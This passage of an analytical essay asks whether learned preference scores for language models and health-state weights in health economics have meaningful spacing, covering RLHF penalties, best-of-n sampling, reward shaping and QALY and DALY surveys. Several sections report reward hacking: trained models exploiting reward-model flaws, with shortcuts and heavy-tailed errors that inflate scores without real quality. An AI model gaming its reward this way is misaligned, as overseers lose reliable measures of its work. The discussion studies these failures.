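Research on people treats the linearity of a scale and the location of its neutral point as separate problems. The Happier Lives Institute explains that comparing improvements in people's lives requires a linear scale, while weighing quality of life against length also requires a neutral point. Its *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) lists estimates from 0.56 to 5.30 on scales from 0 to 10, and much of that spread comes from differences in what people were asked. In one British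 pilot survey, people put the point where life stops being worth living at 1.26 on average, while a group asked for the balance point between satisfied and dissatisfied put that point at 5.30. Both are sensible meanings of "zero", and a zero for a language model's experiences could be ambiguous in the same way.

### Feeling, preference or role-play?

The fitted utilities correlated with models' ratings of their own happiness at 0.47 on average, and the correlation was higher in more capable models. This is some evidence that the two methods are related, but weak evidence about the distances between utilities. Even a very high correlation would not settle those distances. Squaring numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 changes the distances between them, yet the squares have a correlation of 0.97 with the original numbers.

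Williams objects that a model could prefer one conversation to another without either conversation feeling good or bad to it. It could instead be judging how good each conversation was in general. Conversations with a user in crisis and with a user making violent threats score almost the same (−1.34 and −1.33), as one might expect if the model were reporting that both situations are bad. Williams compares this with a chess player who tracks how the game is going without feeling much pleasure or displeasure.

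Role-play is another possibility. The question "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" presupposes that the model can be happy or sad, and the model may answer as a character who can. Williams cites research at Anthropic which found that a model used the same internal representations for its own apparent emotions, its user's and those of fictional characters. One would expect this if the model were tracking characters' emotions, though it doesn't prove that the model has no feelings of its own.

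The best evidence against these alternatives comes from an experiment in which Ren and colleagues gave models a tool for ending a conversation. Models tended to use it more in conversations with low fitted utility. Williams considers this closer to a real test of unpleasantness than verbal reports are. But the correlation was much stronger in some models than in others, and models may have learned to end conversations that they classify as inappropriate. The experiment also did not test whether models try to prolong good conversations.

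Studies of models' internal activity have not resolved this either. Ren and colleagues could predict models' preferences from that activity with 82.9% accuracy, nearly as well as from utilities fitted directly to choices (84.6%). This shows that the activity contains information about preferences, but not that this information causes the choices. Williams considers a 2026 study by Gilg and colleagues stronger evidence of causation. Gilg and colleagues asked models to choose between future tasks, and found that adjusting one model's activity along a "preference" direction changed which task it picked. But the same intervention had no such effect in a larger model, and removing the direction left natural choices almost unchanged.

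These doubts apply to the distances between experiences on the scale as well as to what the scale measures. A model's feelings, its preferences and its judgments about what is good could all rank three experiences in the same order but space them differently. If the utilities of future experiences passed a lottery test perfectly, their spacing would be right for predicting which gambles the model accepts. Treating that spacing as differences in the model's welfare would still require Bernoulli's hypothesis and the assumption that the model's choices express its own interests.

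### Whether the utilities motivate models

*Utility Engineering* found some evidence that models act on their fitted utilities outside forced choices. When asked an open question, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, although naming an option is still a kind of stated choice.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they prefer. They repeated the choice experiments, but not the lottery test, with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome: policies, and lives saved, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices on average. Zhou and Ackerman then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations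 for a competition, and told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome from either the top or bottom third of that model's ranking. Three other models judged pairs of entries without seeing the sponsor's promise.

| What differed between the two prompts | Which entry the figure is for | Share of decided comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility or low-utility outcome | High-utility | 51.2% |
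| Added instruction to make a strong effort, or none | Strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | World-class | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or no outcome mentioned | Harmful | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for the first figure is 48.7% to 53.6%, so any effect of utility on quality was small. The second row shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognise it.

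This experiment involves risk without an explicit gamble, because better work raises the chance that the sponsor funds the promised outcome. An agent that is averse to effort and maximises expected utility should work harder when more utility is at stake. The models showed no clear sign of this. The result is weaker evidence against the fitted distances than it first appears, because the models may not be averse to effort. A model that isn't has equal reason to do its best for any outcome it considers good, including saving lives from a low-ranked group. But such a model should already have been doing its best, and the effort instructions show that it wasn't.

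When Zhou and Ackerman used harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to oppose, the models did write worse entries than they wrote with no outcome at stake, even excluding outright refusals. So the models responded to a plainly bad outcome, but did not detectably respond to how much their own utilities differed between two other outcomes. A rough division of outcomes into good and bad could produce this pattern without a cardinal scale.

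## When does wrong spacing lead an agent to a worse decision?

Whether wrong spacing changes a decision depends on both the score and the options, so one has to check for each decision whether the score is cardinal enough.

### The rescaling test

A score is cardinal enough for a choice between two lotteries if the same lottery has the higher expected value under every plausible order-preserving rescaling of the score. To check this, one can find all the order-preserving rescalings under which that lottery has the higher expected value, then use the evidence about the spacing to judge whether any of the others are plausible.

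With three outcomes, only one ratio of gaps matters. It is B's position on the way from C to A:

k = [s(B) − s(C)] / [s(A) − s(C)].

Suppose lottery L gives A, B and C with chances of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and lottery M gives them with chances of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. If A scores 1, B scores k and C scores 0, L is worth 0.5 + 0.1k and M is worth 0.2 + 0.7k, so M is better whenever k is above 0.5. For the earlier judgments with win rates of 75% and 99%, k was 0.81 under the Bradley–Terry model and 0.78 under Thurstone's. If those are the only plausible curves, the scores are cardinal enough to choose M over L, but not to choose between B for certain and a 0.79 chance of A with C otherwise, because 0.79 lies between the two values of k. A life-satisfaction answer of 6 out of 10 cannot settle either choice, because plausible curvature in survey answers allows any k from 0.31 to 0.89.

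With more outcomes, the climb formula gives a similar check. At each step up the scale, L's gain or loss is its chance of getting at least that far minus the other lottery's chance, multiplied by the learned size of the step. If each learned gap could be too large or too small by a factor of up to f, L is better for every combination of errors if and only if its total gains are more than f² times its total losses. If the gains are three times the losses, for example, L stays ahead as long as every gap is wrong by a factor of less than √3 (about 1.7).

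Failing the test doesn't necessarily lead to large losses. An agent chooses wrongly between B and a gamble on A or C only when the gamble's chance of A lies between the true k and the learned k. The expected loss is therefore at most the error in k times the distance from C to A. If the error is 0.05, the expected loss is at most 5% of that distance, which is small unless C is terrible.

### When one outcome is a disaster

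Suppose a safe act leads to an outcome that scores 3, while a bold act leads to one that scores 5 with probability 0.9 and to a disaster otherwise. If the disaster scores −5, the bold act has an expected score of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4.0 and is the better choice. If the disaster scores −50, the bold act has an expected score of −0.5 and the safe act is better. The three outcomes have the same order in both cases, but the safe act becomes the better choice once the disaster's score falls below −15.

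An agent that wrongly plays safe loses at most 1.8 points, which would happen if the "disaster" were hardly worse than the safe outcome. The loss from wrongly taking the bold act has no limit, because it grows by 0.1 points for every point by which the disaster falls below −15.

Comparisons between outcomes help very little with this choice. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 8 between the safe outcome and the disaster means that people pick the disaster about once in 3,000 comparisons. But refusing the bold act is justified only if the gap is more than 18, which means fewer than one such pick in about 66 million. Even if nobody ever picked the disaster, establishing a gap that large with 95% confidence would take almost 200 million comparisons.

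Careless labels make this worse. If annotators press the wrong button 1% of the time, the safe outcome never wins more than 99% of its comparisons, and the inferred gap never exceeds log(0.99/0.01), about 4.6. The disaster then scores about −1.6 whether its true score is −5 or −50, and the agent takes the bold act. Knowing the error rate hardly helps, because the observed win rate would be 98.97% for a true gap of 8 and 99% for a much larger one.

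Small samples can have the opposite effect. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that an 80% preference can easily look unanimous in a few labels. With three labels, this happens about half the time, and the best-fitting gap between the scores is then infinite. Learned scores can therefore make a disaster look mild or a mild drawback look disastrous, and comparisons are least informative where the stakes are highest.

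Comparing each outcome with the next in a series of intermediate outcomes would take far fewer labels. If people prefer each outcome to the next one 75% of the time, a gap of 18 is about 16 steps, and 1,000 comparisons per step would measure the gap to within about 0.6. That is about 16,000 comparisons instead of 200 million. But these comparisons still measure only how reliably people tell outcomes apart.

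Small errors in fitting near-certain judgments can also upset the ranking of ordinary outcomes. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) considers two options that people have compared only with a much worse third one. People choose the first option over the bad one 99% of the time and the second over the bad one 98% of the time. Two reward models fit the 98% exactly but miss the 99% by about one percentage point, in opposite directions. The model that learns 98.01% predicts a tie between the two good options, while the one that learns 99.99% predicts that the first will beat the second 99.5% of the time. (The paper prints 96%, but its formula gives 99.5%.) With a slightly larger error, the model that predicts a tie would rank the two options in the wrong order.

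### How penalised training uses the spacing

Agents that choose between explicit lotteries are still less common than language models trained on reward scores. Here the developer usually wants a high average score but also subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the same model before this stage of training. For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the reference model's probability of giving response y, and π(y) the trained model's. Training maximises

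Σ π(y)·s(y) − β·Σ π(y)·log[π(y)/π₀(y)].

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they move apart. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the standard solution. The probabilities must sum to 1, so one adds a multiplier λ for that constraint, differentiates with respect to π(y) and sets the result to zero:

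s(y) − β·(log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0.

Rearranging gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + s(y)/β + a constant, which leads to the weighting mentioned earlier:

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y)·exp(s(y)/β).

Adding 7 to every score doesn't change the probabilities, because normalizing them to sum to 1 cancels the extra factor. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so for a fixed β the unit of the scores matters and an interval scale isn't quite enough. A developer can adjust β to correct for the wrong unit, but not for the wrong relative spacing.

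To see how large the effect is, suppose A, B and C have their usual scores of 10, 6 and 0, the reference model produces them 1%, 49% and 50% of the time, and β is 2. The squared scores below are divided by 10 so that they also run from 0 to 10.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1% | 49% | 50% |
| Trained on the original scores | 13% | 83% | 4% |
| Trained on the squared scores | 30% | 60% | 10% |
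| Original scores, reversed penalty | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| Best of four, with either set of scores | 4% | 90% | 6% |

Squaring makes both the best and the worst outcome more than twice as likely. The "reversed penalty" averages the log-ratio of the trained and reference models' probabilities over the reference model's responses instead of the trained model's. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) proves that switching to this penalty is equivalent to keeping the usual one and applying an increasing, convex transformation to the scores. Changing the penalty therefore also changes the effective spacing, even if the reward model stays the same.

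### Picking the best of several responses

The last row of the table shows a method that avoids the problem. In best-of-n sampling, the system draws n responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest score. Any order-preserving rescaling leaves the highest score with the same response. For a model with very many possible responses, *InfAlign* gives the probability of returning y as

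n · π₀(y) · C(y)ⁿ⁻¹,

where C(y) is the share of the model's responses that y beats. The formula contains no scores. A developer can move further from the reference model by raising n, and never needs to know how large any gap is.

Some penalised training also uses only the order of the scores. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with another and derives an optimal policy that draws only from the best-scoring 1/M of the reference model's responses. With M = 4 in the example, that policy would produce A 4% of the time, B 96% and C never, whichever scores it used.

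### Reshaping rewards

Since spacing affects the result of ordinary penalised training, researchers have looked for the best spacing. An early attempt, *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, starts with two responses that beat a reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. A person might see little difference between them, but their Bradley–Terry scores are 2.3 apart. With a β of 1, training therefore multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by 10. The paper proposes training on the logarithm of the probability of beating the reference response, which reduces this factor to 1.01. In the experiments, this also reduced shortcuts that raised the score without improving the response, such as writing every answer as a list or telling users to consult a professional.

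Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared this log-probability reward with several others, including their own method, which uses the probability itself and so stays between 0 and 1. They trained a two-billion-parameter model and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to the starting model's, correcting for length. A model trained on raw scores won only 0.1% of the time because it had learned to exploit flaws in the reward model. The win rate was 47.6% with the log-probability reward and 70.8% with the probability reward.

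The experiment shows that limiting rewards can prevent a collapse, but it gives much weaker evidence about which spacing is right. In the same table, subtracting the lowest score seen so far and dividing by the range gave a win rate of 67.0%, almost as high as the best method's. At any given moment, this rescaling is a positive affine transformation, so it mainly changes the unit, much like using a larger β. Fu and colleagues found that a larger β also helped. They attribute part of their method's benefit to steadier training of the critic, a second network that predicts future reward, and the benefit was smaller with an algorithm that has no critic.

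These two rewards also treat disasters in opposite ways. Neither was designed for choosing between lotteries, but one can apply both to the safe and bold acts, using the safe outcome as the reference:

| Score that the agent averages | Safe act | Bold act, disaster at −5 | Bold act, disaster at −50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 4.0 | −0.5 |
| Probability of beating the reference | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
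| Logarithm of that probability | −0.69 | −0.91 | −5.4 |

Converting the scores to probabilities gives both disasters a value of almost zero, so the agent takes the bold act in both cases. Taking the logarithm flattens only the top of the scale, so the agent takes the safe act in both cases. Each reshaping leads the agent to the wrong choice in one of the two cases, judged by the original scores.

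The percentile scores described earlier have a similar weakness. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) trains on them because they make the constant that normalises the probabilities easy to calculate. With raw scores that follow a standard normal curve and a β of 0.1, estimating that constant would take about 10⁴⁰ samples, because it depends almost entirely on extremely rare high scores. On LeetCode programming problems, the method reached an average pass rate of 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO, a standard method that trains on preferences directly.

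Suppose the worst 0.1% of responses are disastrous and the next 0.1% are merely poor. They are only 0.001 apart on the percentile scale, so with a β of 0.1, training makes the disasters only 1% rarer relative to the poor responses. Percentiles reflect how common responses are, so rare disasters take up little of the scale.

*InfAlign* can deliberately stretch one end of the percentile scale. One transformation, −exp(−10u), where u is the percentile, is meant to protect a model against attackers who repeatedly ask for a harmful answer and keep the worst one. It gives the step from the bottom to the 10th percentile about 8,000 times the weight of the step from the 90th to the top. For users who keep the best of several answers, exp(10u) does the reverse. Such transformations raised win rates by up to 3% to 8%, depending on the task. These gains don't show that the spacing matches welfare, because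 the aim is to win comparisons and the best spacing depends on how answers are selected.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Extremely high scores can make the KL penalty ineffective. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models a learned score as true utility plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence from the reference model, while achieving no more true utility than that model.

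For example, suppose the chance that a response from the reference model scores above t is 1/t². Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a million responses. A trained model that produces them 1% of the time gains at least 10 points on average, with a KL divergence from the reference model of about 0.08. It could instead produce scores above 1,000,000 once in 100,000 responses. This also gains at least 10 points on average, but the divergence is only about 0.00015. If errors cause these scores, none of the gain is real.

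Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility is itself light-tailed but has no upper limit. They examined two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. But they doubt that errors are independent of utility in practice, and both models are small by current standards.

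Whether a distribution of scores has a heavy tail depends on the spacing. In the example, taking logarithms makes the tail exponential and prevents the failure. Kwa and colleagues likewise note that a bounded reward prevents it. But no respacing moves the responses with the largest errors down the ranking, so an agent that picks the highest-scoring of a very large number of responses will still pick them. Kwa and colleagues prove a version of this under slightly stronger assumptions. As the minimum score for selection rises, the average true utility of the selected responses returns to its starting level.

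### Telling errors of spacing from errors of order

Developers usually test reward models by accuracy, the share of pairs that the model puts in the right order. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested spacing separately. They took a high-quality reward model as the ground truth and made a copy that ranked every response identically but placed the scores closer together. They put all the scores on a common scale, then trained the same language model separately with this copy and with each of five ordinary reward models.

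The copy had perfect accuracy, while the ordinary models ranked only 59% to 66% of the language model's own responses correctly. Yet true reward rose significantly more slowly with the copy than with less accurate models. Early on, the variance of the scores across the language model's responses mattered more than accuracy. If likely responses all score about the same, the scores provide little training signal. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses.

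For the first couple of passes, one of the ordinary reward models even did better than the ground truth, which has the right order and spacing by definition. So a spacing that speeds up training isn't necessarily the one that measures how good the responses are. Accuracy matters more as training goes on, because a language model can eventually exploit a reward model's mistakes. For best-of-n sampling, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. This supports the order consistency that Sun and colleagues recommend, but only for methods that use the order alone.

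Even those methods can depend on spacing indirectly. Suppose the safe and bold acts are two pieces of medical advice, and a system has to return one of them. It needs only their order, but the right order depends on how bad the disaster is. Annotators who compare the pieces of advice directly have to weigh the disaster themselves. If a model instead scores the possible outcomes and averages the scores, wrong spacing between outcomes can make it rank the worse advice higher, and best-of-n sampling will then return that advice.

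## How has health economics turned comparisons into weights for decisions?

Health economists have been scoring outcomes and averaging the scores since the early 1970s. A health service may have to choose between a drug that adds two years to some patients' lives and one that relieves other patients' pain. To compare them, analysts give each health state a weight, multiply it by the time patients spend in that state, and add up the results over patients and possible outcomes.

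Health economists usually measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). Full health has a weight of 1 and being dead has a weight of 0, so one year in full health counts as one QALY, as do two years at a weight of 0.5. States that people judge worse than being dead have negative weights. Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) use disability weights, which run the other way, from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. DALYs are the years people lose by dying early plus the disability weight of an illness times the years they live with it.

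An interval scale is not enough to compare QALY gains when treatments change how long people live. Suppose patients would live ten years at a weight of 0.6. One drug adds two years at the same weight, a gain of 1.2 QALYs. Another raises the weight to 0.7 for the original ten years, a gain of 1.0. Subtracting 0.2 from every weight preserves the differences between health states, but it reduces the first drug's gain to 0.8, while the second drug's gain stays at 1.0. Zero therefore has to be the value of being dead. Setting full health at 1 fixes the unit, so analysts can add up results for different illnesses.

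### The Global Burden of Disease weights

The Global Burden of Disease study compares the harm done by diseases and injuries worldwide. Its early disability weights came from a small group of health professionals. *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) replaced them with weights based on surveys of the public. The surveys covered 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 people from 167 countries online.

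Respondents read short, plain descriptions of two people in different states of health and said which person was healthier. The surveys covered 220 states and produced 379,492 answers. A probit regression, a version of the Thurstone model, turned these answers into a position for each state. The positions had no natural zero or unit, so the researchers needed a second type of question to place them between full health and death.

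Some of the internet respondents therefore compared two health programmes. One prevented 1,000 people from getting a rapidly fatal illness, and the other prevented a larger number from getting a nonfatal, lifelong illness. If preventing 5,000 cases of the second illness does as much good as preventing 1,000 deaths, each case is a fifth as bad as a death and the disability weight is 0.2. The researchers asked for these comparisons for only 30 health states. They then fitted a straight line relating those states' positions to the log-odds of their weights, log(w/(1 − w)), and used it to convert the positions of all 220 states into weights.

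This conversion changed the spacing between conditions a great deal. The published weights are 0.005 for mild anaemia, 0.198 for mild multiple sclerosis and 0.707 for severe multiple sclerosis, which puts mild multiple sclerosis 27% of the way from mild anaemia to the severe form. Undoing the log-odds step puts it about 63% of the way on the original comparison scale. An agent choosing between mild multiple sclerosis for certain and a gamble on the other two conditions would accept up to a 63% risk of the severe form if it averaged the comparison scores, but only 27% if it averaged the published weights.

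The researchers used log-odds because earlier evidence suggested that disability weights follow a bell curve on that scale. This assumption matters most for mild states. In a later European version of the survey, the second programme prevented between 1,500 and 10,000 cases, corresponding to weights from 0.67 down to 0.10. If the 2010 survey used similar numbers, no question directly tested a weight below 0.10, yet 26% of the published weights are below 0.05.

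### How far people agreed

Salomon and colleagues found that judgments about disability varied less between cultures than many critics had expected. The positions from each survey had a correlation of at least 0.9 with those from all the data together, except in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. The correlation was 0.89 even between the results from the internet respondents, who were highly educated, and those from respondents in Tanzania, who had the least schooling.

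This is good evidence that people in very different places rank states of health similarly, but weaker evidence that they would agree on the weights. The household surveys left out the question about programmes, so they can't show whether people in those countries make the same trade-offs between illness and death. Two sets of weights can also correlate highly even when their small weights differ greatly. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, based on a 2019 survey of 37,318 people, reports a high correlation with the global weights, but 55 of 226 weights differed by more than a factor of two. Doubling a weight doubles the estimated burden of living with that condition.

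Respondents also judged who was healthier, not whose life was going better. Salomon and colleagues chose this deliberately, because the same loss of health may reduce welfare more in a country without disability insurance. They suggest this focus on health may partly explain why the weight for blindness fell from 0.60 to about 0.20. The resulting weights measure health loss, so using them to measure welfare loss requires a further argument.

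### Revising the weights

*Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) added 30,660 respondents from Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden and increased the number of health states to 235. The new weights correlated at 0.992 with the old ones for the states in both editions, although about half the respondents were the same people.

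Changing a description could matter much more than adding respondents. Adding difficulty in communicating and relating to other people to the description of complete hearing loss raised its weight from 0.033 to 0.215. Adding incontinence to the description of a treated spinal injury below the neck raised its weight from 0.047 to 0.296. The errors were in what respondents were judging, so rescaling could not have corrected them without also changing the weights of other states.

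The anchoring question worked badly in the new surveys. Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, checked whether people became more likely to choose the second programme when it prevented 10,000 cases instead of 1,500. The probability rose by only 0.12 among people with the least education and 0.19 among those with the most, which suggests that many people answered at random. The comparisons of two people's health were much more orderly, so the researchers used those instead and fitted a flexible curve relating the new positions to the 2010 weights.

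The 2013 global weights also kept the 2010 anchor. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* in turn used the 2013 weights as its anchor. All these scales therefore depend on a few answers from the 2010 internet survey, whose respondents were volunteers, nearly all with higher education.

Ock, Ahn and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*, tried to avoid a separate anchoring question by including "full health" and "being dead" among the states that people compared, which puts these endpoints on the same scale as the other states. But nearly everyone prefers a mild illness to being dead, so the estimated distance between those two states depends heavily on the assumed link function.

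### Three methods, three weights

Other researchers ask directly for a weight between 0 and 1. With a rating scale, people mark a point on a line from death to perfect health. In a time trade-off, they say how many years in full health would be as good as, say, ten years in the health state. If the answer is eight years, the weight is 0.8. In a standard gamble, the two possible outcomes are full health and death.

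Morimoto and Fukui (2007), in *Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble*, reviewed 164 articles published up to 1999. Rating scales tended to give the lowest weights and standard gambles the highest. Healthy volunteers gave these average weights to angina, which is chest pain caused by heart disease:

| | Rating scale | Time trade-off | Standard gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
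| Moderate angina | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Severe angina | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

Curing moderate angina is worth 0.28 QALYs a year by the first method and 0.10 by the last. If the cure costs $5,000 a year, each QALY costs about $18,000 or $52,000. The methods don't always fall in this order, though. For patients on haemodialysis, all three averages were between 0.52 and 0.57.

The weight from each method depends on more than the quality of the health state. People who dislike risk demand a high chance of full health before they will risk death, which raises the standard-gamble weight. In a time trade-off, people give up years at the end of life, so discounting the future lowers the weight. Someone who values ten years in a state at 0.8 but discounts the future by 5% a year would accept about 7.6 years in full health, giving a weight of 0.76. Reluctance to lose any years raises the weight.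 A rating involves no sacrifice, so it depends on how people space their answers along the line.

Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, tested whether such influences explain the gap between the last two methods. They asked 97 students to value three states by both methods, then used separate questions to measure how each student weighed losses, probabilities and years of life. Before correction, the standard-gamble weights were higher by 0.09 to 0.13. After correction for all three influences, the differences were 0.01 to 0.04 and no longer statistically significant.

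The result depends on how the researchers made the correction. When they used standard formulas instead of each student's measured curves, a gap of about 0.1 remained. The simple discounting explanation also fits their data poorly, because correcting for how students valued years lowered the time trade-off weights instead of raising them. After correction, both methods gave similar but surprisingly low weights. The weight for a state with slight problems in walking and usual activities was about 0.5, while the Dutch national value is 0.876. The similarity between the corrected weights doesn't show that either method gives the right one.

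### Where to put death

Valuing health states one at a time becomes impractical when there are thousands. EQ-5D, a widely used questionnaire, describes health by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. With five levels for each, it has 3,125 states. *Dealing with the health state 'dead' when using discrete choice experiments* explains that the cost of time trade-off interviews encouraged EQ-5D's developers to try discrete-choice valuation, in which people choose between described states. As with the disability weights, these choices place the states relative to one another, and researchers need other information to place death on the same scale.

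Health economists have turned comparisons into weights by attaching a duration to each health state. If every year counts equally, a choice between ten years with an illness and six years in full health shows whether the illness has a weight above or below 0.6. They have also offered immediate death as an option. In QALY theory, immediate death and zero years of life are both worth nothing, so the two methods should agree on the zero point.

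Pullenayegum, Jonker and colleagues (2025), in *Immediate Death*, compared them using choices by 970 people in Trinidad and Tobago. They also analysed the choices with and without discounting of later years. The same data gave four very different weights for the worst EQ-5D state:

| | Anchored on immediate death | Anchored on zero duration |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 0.34 | −1.03 |
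| Later years count less | −0.21 | −0.54 |

In the top row, ten extra years in the worst state would add 3.4 QALYs if immediate death is set to 0, but subtract 10.3 if zero duration is set to 0. The results differ because people's choices put immediate death at −2.1 on the scale where zero duration is 0. Moving death up to 0 while keeping full health at 1 divides every loss of health by 3.1. This is a positive affine transformation, so it doesn't affect gambles between health states that last equally long, but it does affect any decision that involves death or the length of life.

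Pullenayegum and colleagues recommend the −0.54 version, partly because it comes closest to the −0.61 from earlier time trade-off interviews. The choices support discounting, but at the high rate of 23% a year, which makes a year of life ten years from now worth about a tenth of a year now. Agreement with the interviews helps justify replacing them with a cheaper method, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy because time trade-offs have biases of their own.

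The value people give a health state can also depend on whose health it is. In *An exploration of methods for obtaining 0 = dead anchors*, Shah, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues (2020) interviewed 349 people in Britain about adults' health and the health of a ten-year-old. On a scale where 0 means dead, time trade-offs gave the worst state a negative value for an adult and a value close to 0 for the child. Choices that included durations gave it a negative value for the adult and a positive value for the child. Searching for the states people considered as bad as death gave a negative median value for both.

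Even with a simple rating scale, a health state's weight depends on how people rate death. Shah and colleagues rescale a state's rating by subtracting the rating for death and dividing by the difference between the ratings for full health and death. If people rate full health at 100, the state at 30 and death at 20, the state's weight is (30 − 20)/(100 − 20) = 0.125. If they rate death at 40 instead, the weight is about −0.17.

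### Using a few anchors for many outcomes

The same approach could work for learned welfare scores. Developers could collect many easy comparisons, ask a harder question about a small sample of outcomes, and use the answers to fit a curve that converts the scores of the rest. A flexible curve can also correct a wrong link function, as long as the scores are in the right order and the sample covers the whole range. A straight line like the one in the 2010 study can correct only some distortions.

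Outcomes outside that range are difficult to score. If the anchoring questions cover only moderately bad outcomes, the curve gives only a guess at how much worse a catastrophe is. The choice of anchoring question also affects what the converted scores mean. Answers to questions about health programmes, for example, may partly reflect people's views about how to distribute benefits.

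## What other kinds of feedback could fix the spacing?

Health researchers ask their hardest survey questions about only a few dozen health states, but annotators who compare AI outputs could answer a harder question about every pair. Whitfill and Slocum showed each annotator a prompt with two responses, then asked which was better and the most they would pay to get it instead of the other.

The resulting dataset has over 25,000 judgments from five annotators. They reported that naming a price took about 6–10% longer than picking a response, and they agreed with one another about 67% of the time on a small test set. One annotator put a value of 6.34 on getting an explanation of data structures instead of "#NAME?", which looks like a spreadsheet error that overwrote the original answer. A more formal account of the phrase "nuclear family" was worth only 0.13.

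If w is the price of moving from response y to response y′ on prompt x, training chooses the scores r that minimise

Σ [r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w]².

A gap of 5 then counts as much as five gaps of 1, even when the gaps are on different prompts. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with accurate prices for every pair, these scores always lead to the most preferred feasible model, which ordinal labels cannot guarantee. They also used the same squared error in a version of DPO, which they compared with ordinary DPO in three experiments.

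### Three experiments with prices

The first experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so annotators could judge each model as a whole as well as its separate responses. In 90% of 401 cases, training on prices favoured the model the annotator preferred, compared with 83% for training on ordinal labels. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%, with ties counting as correct for both. This is good evidence that prices help with trade-offs between prompts. But the same annotators supplied the prices and the overall judgments, so some annotators may have reached their overall judgments by adding up their own prices.

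In the second experiment, an existing reward model supplied the labels in place of a human. One language model learned from the exact gaps between the reward model's scores, and another learned only from which response scored higher. The first gained 50% more true reward, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than the second did after 14,000. These labels contained no noise, so the experiment shows how much perfect cardinal feedback would help, but the prices people give are much less reliable.

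The third experiment trained on the real prices. On new pairs, training with and without prices favoured the better response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When Whitfill and Slocum weighted the pairs by price, the figures were 56.7% with prices and 52.8% without. Ordinary DPO, which ignores prices, did better on pairs that differed mainly in style (66.7% to 55.6%), as would be expected if prices shift training towards more important improvements. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that measures how often a model's answers beat GPT-4's, the win rates were 5.9% with prices and 3.8% without. Both rates are low, and they give no margins of error for them. The advantage of training with prices on the price-weighted measure also varied from 4 to 28 percentage points across three settings of the penalty β.

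### Do the prices refute Bradley–Terry?

The Bradley–Terry model assumes logistic noise in each comparison, but it allows any distribution of true gaps across a dataset. If every pair had a true gap of exactly 1, the model could still describe people's choices perfectly. Whitfill and Slocum are therefore wrong to say that the model implies a logistic distribution of prices, which they contrast with the sharper peak and thinner tails of the real distribution. A better test would collect many prices for the same pair and check how they spread around their average, but each pair in the training data has only one price.

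Their other evidence is that a model trained on prices predicted new prices with 56% less squared error than one trained on ordinal labels. Part of that improvement could appear even if the prices were pure noise, because minimising squared error pulls predictions towards the average. Always predicting the average gives half the squared error of predictions that vary as much as the prices but are unrelated to them.

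### What a price measures

The proof assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to a person. This is nearly true for small sums, but it fails for disasters. Suppose someone has $50,000 and their welfare grows with the logarithm of their wealth. To avoid a loss of welfare D, they would pay up to

50,000 × (1 − e^(−D)) dollars.

A person who would pay $5 to avoid a small loss would pay $10 to avoid one twice as bad. But if the same person would pay $31,600 to avoid a large loss, they would pay only $43,200 to avoid one twice as bad. Prices therefore understate how much worse a catastrophe is than an ordinary bad outcome.

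Richer people will also tend to pay more for the same gain in welfare. Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each annotator's prices by their standard deviation, which puts the prices on a similar scale across annotators. But this also removes any real difference in how much the responses matter to each annotator.

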